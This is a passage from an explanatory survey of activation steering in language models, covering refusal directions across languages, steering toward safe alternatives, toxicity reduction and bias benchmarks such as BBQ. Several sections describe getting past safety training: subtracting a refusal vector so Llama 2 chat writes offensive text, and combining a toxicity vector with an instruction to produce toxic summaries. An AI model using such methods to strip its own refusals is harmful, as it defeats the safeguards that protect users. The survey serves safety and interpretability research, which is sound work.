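A model can have parallel refusal directions in two languages and still be less safe in one of them, because harmful and harmless prompts may lie closer together in that language. Wang and colleagues measured this separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups are compact and far apart and near 0 when they overlap. In the Llama model, the score was 0.50 for English but only 0.22 to 0.32 for German, Thai, Yoruba and Chinese, even though the refusal direction was much the same in all five languages.

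*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the study on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with three languages that have less training text.

| Language | Harmful requests answered without steering | After adding the English vector | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
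| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

The Belarusian direction was close to the English one. At layer 30, where Ivanova had extracted the English vector, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to it (cosine similarity of about −0.01). But the similarity rose in later layers, peaking around layers 35 to 40. Tajik's similarity to English peaked earlier, around layers 20 to 25. A comparison at layer 30 alone would have suggested that Bashkir had no related refusal signal.

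The equation for harmfulness and refusal suggests one reason for the mismatch. If the model refuses a fraction $p$ of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones, the difference in means is $2H + 2pR$. In the unsteered results, $p$ is about 0.95 for English and 0.12 for Bashkir, so a Bashkir vector would contain about an eighth as much of the refusal component as an English one. Dropping the harmful prompts that the model is likely to answer should reduce this problem, but it leaves fewer prompts to average.

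This would also explain why the English vector more than halved the number of harmful requests answered in Bashkir. The model can refuse in Bashkir, but Bashkir prompts rarely trigger refusal. Poor translations could have contributed too. Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of the three languages, checked the translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about Bashkir.

### Steering towards explained alternatives

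A model that replies only "I can't answer that" is safe but not very helpful. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses two steering vectors to make a model refuse a harmful request and then suggest a safe alternative.

The refusal vector comes from contrasting harmful requests that the model refuses with harmful requests that it answers. Because both sets are harmful, the $H$ terms in the earlier equation cancel, leaving $2R$ without the harmfulness that the original contrast mixed with refusal.

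The second vector comes from contrasting two kinds of refusal to the same harmful requests. One system prompt instructs the model to refuse in a sentence, explain why the request is unsafe and suggest a safe alternative. The other instructs it to give only a one-sentence refusal. The resulting vector may still contain some refusal, so the researchers use projection removal to take out its component along the refusal vector.

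The strengths change as the model writes. At token $i$ of a reply with a limit of $T$ tokens, they are

$$\lambda_{\text{ref}}(i) = \lambda_{\text{ref}}^{(0)}\left(1 - \sqrt{i/T}\right), \qquad \lambda_{\text{alt}}(i) = \lambda_{\text{alt}}^{(0)}\left(1 + \sqrt{i/T}\right)$$

For the Llama model, the initial strengths were 1.5 for refusal and 1.0 for the alternative, with a limit of 512 tokens. By token 128, the refusal strength had fallen to 0.75 and the alternative strength had risen to 1.5, so the reply started as a refusal and moved towards an explanation and a suggestion.

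Kwon and colleagues also steer selectively. They compute the cosine similarity between the prompt's final activation and the refusal vector at each layer, and steer only if the average is positive. In the Llama model, 96% of the prompts that triggered steering were harmful, but the test missed about 23% of harmful prompts. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell slightly, from 74.6% to 74.3%. An earlier method, which was often triggered by mathematics questions, reduced it to 0.4%.

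Across four collections of harmful requests, using the refusal and alternative vectors together raised the share of the Llama model's replies that offered an alternative from 24.5% to 74.6%, as judged by GPT-4o. Replies with a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1% of the total, but replies with an unsafe one also rose, from about 2% to about 13%. Adding the refusal vector reduced the share of alternatives that were unsafe to 18%, from a quarter with the alternative vector alone.

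The benefit also depended on the model. The Qwen model already offered alternatives in about 90% of its replies, and steering reduced the share of replies with safe alternatives from 84.3% to 83.1%.

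## What has the method shown about toxicity?

Steering can make a pretrained model's text much less toxic, and adding the difference in means does this about as well as several more elaborate methods. Steering a chat model to write toxic text has proved much harder. This may be partly because comparing toxic and clean prompts reveals little about writing toxic replies.

### Why toxic text is hard to contrast

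Real toxic comments rarely come with polite versions of the same text, and those in Jigsaw, a widely used collection of labelled online comments, do not. They include insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on identity groups. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, took 2,000 toxic comments and 2,000 comments with no toxicity label from this collection. Unpaired sets like these can differ in topic, length and style as well as toxicity.

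In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) used Claude 3 Sonnet to write pairs of short texts on 20 subjects, one hostile and the other giving the same information neutrally. They removed duplicates and texts of unusual length from 1,000 candidates, then kept a random 500. Both texts in a pair cover the same topic, but the toxic ones are one model's imitation of toxicity.

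Even perfectly matched texts leave the problem that reading toxic text is different from writing it. Let $T$ be the change in the activation when a model reads toxic text, $W$ the change when it is about to write some, and $R$ the change when it is about to refuse. A pretrained model simply continues its input, so toxic prompts often lead to toxic continuations. If they do so in an extra fraction $p$ of cases, the difference in means is roughly

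$$\Delta_{\text{pretrained}} = T + pW$$

A chat model usually answers toxic prompts politely or declines. If it refuses an extra fraction $q$ of them, the difference is closer to

$$\Delta_{\text{chat}} = T + qR$$

This vector contains almost no $W$. Adding it to a chat model could make the model refuse more often without making it any ruder.

Comparing replies instead of prompts is one way round this. Diaconescu's bachelor's thesis, *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs* (2026), computed a vector for a Llama model from 200 pairs of replies, where a user had preferred one reply in each pair. Applying the vector at a strength of 0.6 brought the toxicity scores of the model's replies 24% closer to those of the preferred replies. Nearly all of the improvement came from sensitive or borderline prompts.

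A vector for preferred replies differs slightly from a vector for toxicity. When a user wrote that assisted suicide should be illegal, the preferred reply had a higher toxicity score than the unsteered one because it engaged with the argument. Steering made the model hedge, which moved its reply further from what the user wanted.

### The failed ToxiGen direction

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, tried to find a toxicity direction and could not. They had already found sets of directions that control whether a model judges simple statements true, using the optimisation method that Wollschläger and colleagues developed for refusal. For toxicity they used ToxiGen, a dataset of 274,000 toxic and benign phrases about minority groups. Karlekar and colleagues use the same dataset to test whether directions carry over between groups.

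Two candidate toxicity directions were tested by projection removal. The first was the difference in activations between a model that writes toxic text and one that doesn't. Removing it made the output unintelligible, perhaps because the two models differ in much more than toxicity. The second was the difference between mean activations on toxic and benign phrases. Removing it eliminated outright statements that the model could not respond, but the model still declined to write anything toxic.

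One would expect this if the difference in means was close to $T + qR$. Removing some of $R$ could change how the model declines, but nothing in the contrast represented the model writing toxic text, since its replies to the more and less toxic prompts probably did not differ in toxicity.

Removal is also an odd test for a direction that makes a model write toxic text, because removing it should make the text cleaner. Toxic output after the removal would suggest that the direction normally triggers refusal. Yu and colleagues don't report adding the direction, so their result doesn't rule out a usable toxicity direction in the model. It does show that a large dataset is not enough when its labels describe the input and the researcher wants to change the output.

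The failure also stopped the search for further directions, because the optimisation relied on example replies generated with a working direction.

### Matching the spread as well as the mean

Much of the work on reducing toxicity uses pretrained models, where refusal is less of an obstacle. The main question has been whether shifting activations by a constant is enough. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, found that individual coordinates of a Gemma model's activations often have different spreads for toxic and non-toxic sentences. A constant shift doesn't change the spread, so it can produce values that rarely occur in non-toxic text.

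Their method, Linear-AcT, treats each coordinate separately and both stretches and shifts it:

$$T(a) = \omega a + \beta$$

To fit the map, they sort the coordinate's values in each set and match the smallest toxic value with the smallest non-toxic one, the next smallest with the next, and so on. They then fit a line by least squares. The sorting does the matching, so the texts don't have to come in pairs. If $\tilde a$ and $\tilde b$ are the sorted values minus their means $m_a$ and $m_b$, then

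$$\omega = \frac{\sum_i \tilde a_i \tilde b_i}{\sum_i \tilde a_i^2}, \qquad \beta = m_b - \omega m_a$$

The published formula has $\tilde b_i^2$ in the denominator, but least squares gives $\tilde a_i^2$.

Suppose a coordinate has the values 4, 5 and 6 for three toxic texts and 0, 2 and 4 for three non-toxic ones. The means are 5 and 2, so a constant shift subtracts 3.

| | Values | Mean | Distance between neighbours |
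|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Non-toxic | 0, 2, 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Toxic after the constant shift | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Toxic after the linear map | 0, 2, 4 | 2 | 2 |

For the linear map, the formula gives $\omega = (2 + 0 + 2)/(1 + 0 + 1) = 2$ and $\beta = 2 - 2 \times 5 = -8$. The map is $T(a) = 2a - 8$, which matches both the mean and the spread.

Stretching can also move a value further from the non-toxic values. If a new text has the value 9, for example, the map turns it into 10. When reducing toxicity, Rodríguez and colleagues therefore leave a coordinate unchanged if its value is outside the range in the toxic set, which here is 4 to 6. They also fit the maps one layer at a time, in order, running the model with the earlier maps in place, because each map changes what later layers receive.

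They tested the method on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence beginnings that tend to produce toxic continuations. The table shows the percentage of continuations that a classifier labeled toxic, using the best layers and strength for each method.

| Method | Gemma2-2B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17 | 5.80 |
| Activation addition from one pair of prompts | 3.96 | 5.57 |
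| AURA, which dampens neurons that respond to toxicity | 2.12 | 1.90 |
| ITI-C, which adds a probe's direction | 0.74 | 1.60 |
| Mean-AcT, a constant shift at many layers | 0.54 | 1.38 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.56 | 1.35 |

Both versions of AcT reduced toxicity by a factor of four to eight, while accuracy on a test of academic knowledge fell by 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points. Linear-AcT did no better than the constant shift. With either one, five or six of every thousand continuations from the Gemma model were still toxic.

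The choice of coordinates may be one reason. The effect of stretching each coordinate separately depends on the coordinate system, unlike the effect of shifting by the difference in means, and the coordinates of the residual stream are partly arbitrary. When Rodríguez and colleagues made a model write about particular concepts, matching the spread did seem to make the strength easier to choose. Linear-AcT worked best at about full strength, as expected from the theory, while the constant shift worked best at about 2.5 times full strength.

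### Training the maps of all layers together

Linear-AcT fits each map without considering its effect on later layers. LinEAS, which Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, introduced, uses the same kind of map but trains the maps of all layers together. Its loss is a sliced Wasserstein distance, which here means comparing the two sets one coordinate at a time and adding up the results. For one coordinate, with sorted values $u_i$ for the steered toxic texts and $v_i$ for the non-toxic ones, the loss is

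$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (u_i - v_i)^2$$

In the example above, the constant shift leaves a loss of $(1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67$, and the linear map leaves zero. Training adjusts every $\omega$ and $\beta$ to reduce the total loss over all coordinates and layers.

The researchers used only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic comments from Jigsaw, without pairing them. The table gives the percentage of toxic replies to 2,546 prompts designed to provoke toxicity.

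| Model | No steering | ITI-C | Linear-AcT | LinEAS | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 23.1 | 18.2 | 13.9 | 12.7 | 7.9 |
| Gemma2-2B | 13.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 18.6 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 12.1 | 5.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 25.2 | 20.7 | 16.0 | 15.4 | 6.6 |

Joint training clearly helped on the Gemma model, but it made little difference on the two Qwen models and did not help on DeepSeek. Reinforcement learning did best throughout, although its reward came from the same classifier that scored the results. It also took about 99 minutes, compared with 9 minutes for LinEAS and 16 seconds for Linear-AcT.

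With an added penalty on the number of coordinates changed, LinEAS could edit about 1% of them in Qwen-7B and still reduce toxicity about as much as without the penalty. Asking the models to continue in a non-toxic way increased toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts in three of the four models.

Ordinary contrastive activation addition did poorly in the same experiment. It barely changed toxicity when applied at one middle layer. Applying it at every layer reduced toxicity but also lowered the Gemma model's accuracy on academic questions from 53% to 27%, close to chance. These results may understate what a single vector can do, since the researchers used few comments and a fixed strength of 1. Makarov used 2,000 comments per set and a strength of 3, and removed 76 to 85% of the toxicity by adding the difference in means at one layer, although median perplexity rose by about a third.

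### Different shifts for different kinds of toxicity

If threats and insults occupy different regions of activation space, one shift would not suit both. CHaRS, a method by Abdullaev and colleagues, groups the toxic and non-toxic activations into separate sets of clusters, then maps the toxic clusters onto the non-toxic ones in a way that keeps the movement small. It moves each activation by a weighted mixture of the clusters' shifts, giving nearby clusters more weight. Abdullaev and colleagues report less toxicity with CHaRS than with Linear-AcT.

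Makarov shows why the clusters may change little. If cluster $i$ contains a share $p_i$ of the toxic activations and gets the shift $D_i$, then

$$\sum_i p_i D_i = \Delta$$

however the clusters are matched. Suppose the shift is $-2$ for a cluster with three quarters of the activations and $-6$ for one with the remaining quarter. The average is $-3$. A different matching might give $-4$ and $0$, but the average would still be $-3$. CHaRS can therefore differ from the difference in means only when an activation's weights differ from the cluster sizes.

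With the settings in the published code, CHaRS hardly differs from a constant shift at every layer. The code computes four clusters from averages of whole texts, and the clusters lie close together compared with their distance from any single token. In Makarov's tests on two models, the two methods were statistically equivalent, to within 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity.

Makarov then built a version that used 32 clusters of individual tokens and gave much more weight to the nearest clusters. At a strength of 3, it left 37 to 39% less toxicity than the difference in means on a Gemma model, and 51 to 61% less on a Granite model. The advantage held on Granite with two other toxicity classifiers, but on Gemma with only one of them. A nearly constant vector built from the same clusters also left about 30% less toxicity than the difference in means, so much of the gain may come from finding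 a better single direction rather than from treating each token differently.

Varying the strength from token to token may be more useful. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) added variable strength to existing methods and got higher knowledge scores and lower perplexity at any given level of toxicity. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) uses control theory to calculate the edits. Its method reduced toxic continuations from 8.42% to 0.06% on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, while perplexity rose from 17.9 to 21.1.

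### Making chat models write toxic summaries

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian tried the opposite, adding toxicity to summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers. They computed the difference in means from 100 of their matched pairs and tested 13 models. Vectors computed the same way for sentiment, reading level and topic worked well. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, adding the sentiment vector at strength 2 raised the average sentiment score from $-0.08$ to $0.79$ on a scale from $-1$ to $1$.

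The toxicity vector had almost no effect until the strength reached about 2. At higher strengths, the summaries often collapsed into repeated toxic words. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, summary quality fell sharply above strength 1, so the text got worse before it became toxic. Subtracting the vector showed no reduction in toxicity because the ordinary summaries contained almost none.

Braun and colleagues conclude that the vector captures toxicity and that safety training keeps the models from expressing it coherently. The repeated words are weak evidence that the vector captures toxicity. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that a large enough vector determines the next token almost by itself, so a vector that contained only toxic vocabulary would have the same effect.

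Combining steering with an instruction to use toxic language gives better evidence. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the combination produced toxic summaries at moderate steering strengths without a complete loss of quality, which neither steering nor the instruction did alone. This suggests that the vector can help the model write toxic text once something else has weakened its tendency to avoid doing so.

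### Toxic pretraining data

How well a model represents toxicity also depends on its training data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus text from the forum 4chan, which made up between 0 and 25% of the data.

They expected rare concepts to share directions with unrelated ones, because a model has more features to represent than dimensions. In a toy model with 12 features and 4 dimensions, they measured each feature's largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature. The more common a feature was in the training data, the smaller this overlap was.

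The larger models fitted this pattern. Linear probes trained on ToxiGen detected toxicity slightly better in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the one with none. Accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on average across attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, but more heads reached high accuracy. This matters for steering because Li and colleagues edited only the 30 best heads.

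Without steering, the model with 10% 4chan data was more toxic than the clean one, but steering reduced its toxicity much more. The table gives average toxicity scores from 0 to 100 and the prediction loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

| 4chan data | Steering | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
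| None | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Comparing the models at the same steering strength exaggerates the benefit, because strong steering damaged the model with 4chan data more than the clean one. Medium steering of the model with 4chan data gave nearly the same prediction loss as strong steering of the clean one. In that comparison, the model with 4chan data was less than half as toxic on ToxiGen prompts but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. With weak steering, it was less toxic on both, at almost the same loss. The benefit also shrank when the 4chan share rose above 10%, so making a concept more separable didn't always make steering more effective.

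## What has the method shown about social bias?

Researchers have used contrastive prompt sets to improve models' scores on several bias benchmarks. A score can improve because the model relies less on stereotypes, but also because it no longer represents the social group or because it answers fewer questions.

### Different directions need different pairs

The direction for a group attribute, such as gender, differs from the direction for stereotyped judgement, and both differ from the direction for answering without evidence. Finding each one requires its own contrastive prompt pairs.

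| Concept | Positive text | Negative text | How to balance the sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | "Her neighbour repaired the fence" | "His neighbour repaired the fence" | Use the same jobs, traits and sentences for both genders |
| Stereotyped judgement | "Who couldn't use the phone?", answered "the grandfather" | The same question, answered "the grandson" | Add questions whose stereotyped answer is the younger person, such as who drove too fast |
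| Answering without evidence | The same question, answered with either person | The same question, answered "it's impossible to tell" | Name each person equally often |

*Bi-Directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) also separates two problems: a model's output may change when only the group named in the prompt changes, and a model may predict a person's group from a stereotyped cue, as in "The gender of this sensitive person is". In a Llama 3.1 model, "gentle" and "nurturing" were among the adjectives that led to the most lopsided predictions about gender.

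An early attempt to remove a gender direction had mixed results. In an online post, Fabien, of SaferAI, optimised a gender direction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using pairs of sentence openings such as "She took" and "He took", which lead to "her" and "his". Swapping two sentences' components along this direction largely swapped the model's next-word predictions too. This also worked on harder sentences, such as ones about a person's favourite colour, and in French, although the training sentences were in English. Fabien later added that removing the direction did not consistently reduce bias on gender benchmarks.

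One reason may be that removing the pronoun's effect, $G$, can leave the effect of fitting the stereotype, $S$, in place, as in the earlier equation for the nurse and surgeon sentences.

Removing a group direction makes most sense when the group should have no influence, as in hiring. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) edits race and gender directions for this purpose. It also reports that realistic details, such as information about a company's culture, brought back race and gender bias of up to 12% in models that had seemed fair in simpler tests. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) uses group directions to audit models for bias, because it is difficult to change a concept like race precisely by editing the text alone.

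### Steering Llama 2 towards bias

In an early study of stereotyped judgement, *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering*, Lu and Rimsky (2024) encountered refusals from the model, a 7-billion-parameter chat model that is now several generations old. They took stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences from the StereoSet dataset, added gender examples of their own, and turned these into questions with two lettered answers. They then computed a difference in means for gender, race and religion.

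Researchers tested bias vectors on prompts such as "The Muslim man worked as a". Without steering, the model completed the gender prompts with stereotypes but refused the prompts about race and religion. Adding a bias vector made it refuse all the example prompts, including those about gender, although the vector was expected to produce more stereotypes. The model still refused at much higher strengths.

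The vectors' cosine similarities with a refusal vector did not predict this result. In the middle and later layers, all three similarities were negative, so adding the vectors moved the activation away from refusal at the edited layer. Perhaps the added stereotyped content triggered refusal in later layers. Ong and colleagues' results also showed that a direction's cosine similarity with refusal is a poor guide to its effect on refusal.

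When Lu and Rimsky also subtracted the refusal vector, the model wrote more offensive text, often after an apology. Subtracting the refusal vector alone gave only generic completions. The race vector also led to hostile completions about religion, which suggests that the vectors shared a component. The vectors were more similar in the chat model than in the base model it was trained from. Lu and Rimsky suggest that safety training led the model to group different biases as things to refuse.

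The steering evidence consists of a few sample replies, and some don't show the expected effect. For example, with the gender vector added and the refusal vector subtracted, the model wrote that the woman and the man both worked as doctors.

### A gender direction without labelled pairs

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, used the model's own answers to sort the prompts. They asked eight models, with 1.8 to 13 billion parameters, which gender a sentence indicated. Each prompt $x$ then got the score

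$$s_x = P(\text{female words}) - P(\text{male words})$$

Prompts with scores above 0.05 formed the female set, those below −0.05 formed the male set, and the rest were neutral. If $a_x$ is the activation for prompt $x$ and $\bar a_0$ is the average for the neutral prompts, the vector for the female set is

$$v_F = \frac{\sum_x s_x\,(a_x - \bar a_0)}{\sum_x s_x}$$

A prompt with a score of 0.9 therefore counts nine times as much as one with a score of 0.1. They computed the male vector in the same way, scaled both to length 1 and subtracted one from the other.

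To reduce bias, they removed the projection onto this direction at one layer. Their bias score is the root mean square of $s_x$, which is zero if the model never favours either gender. The average score over the eight models fell from 0.57 without steering to 0.28 with the ordinary difference in means and 0.18 with the weighted version. The weighted version did better in six models, tied in one and did slightly worse in one. The largest difference was in Llama 3.1, where the ordinary direction lowered the score from 0.65 to 0.60 and the weighted one lowered it to 0.32.

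However, many of the sentences stated the person's gender outright, so a confident answer was correct rather than biased. A score near zero shows that removing the direction stopped the model from reporting gender, but it is much weaker evidence that doing so reduced stereotyping.

A second test came closer to measuring social bias because it counted many answers. Cyberey and colleagues gave a small Qwen model 100 feminine and 100 masculine first names and asked what job each person had in various industries. The model's answers for the two groups differed most on "software engineer" and "product manager" in technology, and on "nurse" and "doctor" in healthcare. Removing the direction narrowed the gap for most of the common job titles.

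The direction needed adjusting for new tasks. Another version of the paper, *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025), describes a test in which the model filled in missing pronouns. Most projections were too far towards the female side, so the edit did too little for sentences where the model favoured "he". Subtracting the average activation of a third of the new sentences improved the result.

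Cyberey and colleagues also computed a race direction from texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. Steering along it changed which race two models predicted for the writer. The two sets differ in dialect, though, so the direction may represent dialect as much as race.

### Steering vectors as a bias treatment

In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) targeted stereotyped judgement directly, using multiple-choice questions from the bias benchmark BBQ. Each pair contrasted a less stereotyped answer letter with a more stereotyped one. For each of eight kinds of bias, they used the first principal component of 300 pair differences from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as the vector. For six of the eight, the vector worked better when each question began with an instruction to consider the relevant bias.

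The table compares steering with three alternatives: an instruction to be fair, light fine-tuning on the same data, and Self-Debias, which makes the model check its own candidate replies for bias. Scores are averages out of 100, where higher is better. CLEAR-Bias uses prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and the StereoSet score is higher when a model stereotypes less and models language better.

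| Method | BBQ | CLEAR-Bias | StereoSet | Academic knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 52.1 | 68.5 | 70.6 | 50.7 |
| Instruction to be fair | 61.1 | 73.7 | 67.3 | 34.4 |
| Self-Debias | 55.4 | 70.1 | – | 41.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 58.4 | 70.7 | 79.4 | 27.3 |
| Steering vectors | 65.0 | 76.8 | 71.6 | 46.8 |

Steering raised the BBQ score by 12.8 points and the CLEAR-Bias score by 8.3, with the smallest loss of academic knowledge. It did best on seven of the eight kinds of bias in BBQ, all but religion. But the comparison may overstate steering's advantage, because the fine-tuning had probably gone wrong. The fine-tuned model scored 27.3% on academic questions with four options, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

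In one example, the police stopped a car carrying David Li and Timothy Schneider for speeding, and the question was who was driving. The original model chose David Li. After steering, it chose "Can't answer", which was correct because the passage didn't identify the driver.

A model could also improve this much by declining more questions of every kind. "Can't answer" is correct for half of BBQ's questions, so a model that always declined would score about 50%, close to the untreated model's 52.1%. To reach 65%, the steered model must have answered some of the other half correctly, but overall accuracy doesn't show how much of the gain came from declining more often.

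### How BBQ scores bias

BBQ has two kinds of question. An ambiguous question gives too little information to choose between two people, so the correct answer is the "unknown" option. For example, a 62-year-old and a 29-year-old had a meeting, and the question is who forgot about it. A disambiguated question adds the missing information, perhaps that the 29-year-old slept through the meeting, so the correct answer names a person.

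Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, show that the bias score for ambiguous questions combines two quantities. Let $c$ be the answer rate, which is the share of questions on which the model names a person, and let $p$ be the share of those answers that fit the stereotype. Then

$$s_{\text{amb}} = c\,(2p_{\text{amb}} - 1), \qquad s_{\text{dis}} = 2p_{\text{dis}} - 1$$

The signed preference, $2p - 1$, is 1 if every answer fits the stereotype, 0 if the answers are balanced and −1 if every answer goes against the stereotype. The score for disambiguated questions is this preference, with no answer-rate factor.

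Suppose a model names a person in 900 of 1,000 ambiguous questions, and 630 of those answers (70%) fit the stereotype. The answer rate is 0.9, the signed preference is $2 \times 0.7 - 1 = 0.4$, and the bias score is $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$. After steering, the model names a person in only 450 questions, and 315 of those answers fit the stereotype. That is still 70%, so the signed preference is still 0.4, but the bias score halves to $0.45 \times 0.4 = 0.18$ because the model names a person half as often.

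Declining is the right response to an ambiguous question, so this isn't simply a mistake in the benchmark. But it is a problem if the model also declines when the passage contains the answer.

### The October 2026 test

Li and colleagues built on a finding by Buttigieg and colleagues (2026) that contrastive directions for bias can encode confidence and make a model decline to answer. They tested five models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Their main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 28,824 questions in 11 categories. They computed the direction as the difference between the mean activations for stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers, without using the "unknown" option.

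They edited each activation with a stronger form of projection removal,

$$a' = a - \alpha\,(a \cdot u)\,u$$

with $\alpha = 8$. Ordinary removal uses $\alpha = 1$. At 8, a projection of 2 becomes −14, so the edit reverses the component and makes it seven times as large. Li and colleagues describe this setting as a stress test rather than a typical case.

The ambiguous score fell in all 11 categories, by 0.143 on average. The disambiguated score fell in 8 categories, rose for age and religion, and did not change for disability. Averaged over all 11, it fell by only 0.020. The preference column in the table below shows each ambiguous score divided by the answer rate.

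| Category | Answer rate | Ambiguous score | Preference on ambiguous questions | Disambiguated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 0.892 → 0.542 | 0.373 → 0.020 | 0.418 → 0.037 | 0.065 → 0.019 |
| Physical appearance | 0.915 → 0.815 | 0.420 → 0.071 | 0.459 → 0.087 | 0.066 → −0.005 |
| Age | 0.979 → 0.652 | 0.344 → 0.101 | 0.351 → 0.155 | 0.007 → 0.027 |
| Religion | 0.845 → 0.485 | 0.075 → 0.072 | 0.089 → 0.148 | 0.017 → 0.075 |

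For religion, the published score barely changed because a lower answer rate offset a stronger preference for the stereotype. But the same division shows that this preference fell on ambiguous questions in the other ten categories. If only the answer rates had changed, the average ambiguous score would have fallen by about 0.042, less than a third of the actual fall, so the confound doesn't explain most of the improvement in this experiment.

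A wider search of 99 combinations of settings gave a similar result. The answer rate typically accounted for only 4% of the change in stereotyped answers. It accounted for more than half of the change in 17% of the combinations, and for more than the whole change in 11%, where the model's preference had moved the wrong way.

The disambiguated results should also be read with care, because most of those scores were close to zero before steering and had little room to improve. In four of the eight categories where the score fell, it was already negative and moved further from zero. This is a decrease on BBQ's scale, but it means a stronger tendency to choose answers that go against the stereotype.

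Steering also changes which questions the model answers, which can affect the bias score. In one sample, the disambiguated score seemed to get worse by 0.086, but the difference was only 0.039 after Li and colleagues reweighted the question templates to match those the model had originally answered.

### Declining when the answer is known

Steering did the clearest damage on questions that the model should have answered. Li and colleagues tested 250 ambiguous and 250 disambiguated questions in each of six categories. Steering changed 23.1% of answers to the ambiguous questions to "unknown", but it also changed 20.8% of answers to the disambiguated questions, for which "unknown" is always wrong.

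These mistakes were concentrated in two categories, religion (83.2%) and gender identity (32.8%), and the rate was no more than 4.4% in any of the other four. With steering, accuracy on the disambiguated religion questions was 8.4%, compared with an average of 48.4% across the categories without steering. In a further control for religion, the direction affected stereotyped answers no more than random directions of the same length did.

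To see why the direction worked so unevenly, Li and colleagues compared it with a gradient, which shows how a small change in the activation would change the model's scores for the options. They computed the gradient of the anti-stereotyped option's score minus the stereotyped option's score, and removed its component along the gradient for "unknown". The contrastive direction's average cosine similarity with the result was −0.016, about what two random directions would give. A small step along the contrastive direction would therefore hardly change the model's preference between the two people, although a large step still can, because gradients describe only small changes.

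Li and colleagues conclude that the direction mainly represents willingness to answer, but one of their arguments for this doesn't work. They estimated a separate direction for non-committal answers and removed its component from the contrastive direction. The result had a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 with the original, which they interpret as evidence that the two directions are nearly the same. But if the two directions were nearly the same, removing one from the other would have left almost nothing. The high similarity implies that the removed component was less than a tenth of the contrastive direction's length.

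A one-line instruction worked better than either steering method on the age questions. It lowered the study's measure of preference by 0.046, while activation addition lowered it by 0.026 and projection removal raised it by 0.029. The instruction also made the model answer less often, so, like steering, it did not change preference alone.

Llama-3.2-3B showed the opposite pattern. The disambiguated score fell in all six categories tested, and the ambiguous score fell in none. The answer rate did not change in three categories and changed by at most 0.13 in the others. Li and colleagues call this a genuine change in preference, which it is, but it often overshot, leaving the disambiguated score further from zero than it began in five of the six categories. In one, the score went from 0.083 to −0.381.

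StereoSet is a useful comparison because its third option is an unrelated sentence, not a reasonable way to decline. Steering hardly changed how often four models chose a meaningful option there, and it changed their preference for stereotypes by only −0.031 to 0.019.

### Computing a direction from gradients

Li and colleagues' alternative, Gradient-Constrained Direction Design, uses the gradient as the steering direction. For a set of training questions, they calculate the average gradients of the scores for the anti-stereotyped option ($g_A$), the stereotyped option ($g_S$) and the "unknown" option ($g_U$). With $\hat g_U$ the unit vector along $g_U$, the direction is

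$$w \propto (g_A - g_S) - \big[(g_A - g_S) \cdot \hat g_U\big]\,\hat g_U$$

If $g_A - g_S = (3, 4)$ and $\hat g_U = (0, 1)$, the formula gives $(3, 0)$. A small step along this direction raises the score of the anti-stereotyped option relative to the stereotyped one without changing the score for "unknown".

They applied both directions with the same form of projection removal, again at strength 8, and tested them on new question templates in all 11 categories.

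| | No steering | Contrastive direction | Gradient-based direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of "unknown" answers | – | +7.1 points | −0.5 points |
| Accuracy on disambiguated questions | 48.3% | 45.8% | 49.3% |
| Change in preference for the stereotype | – | −0.004 | −0.016 |

The gradient-based direction also did much less damage to the model. In a test on the age questions, it raised perplexity from 11.6 to 12.8, while the contrastive direction raised it to 101.3.

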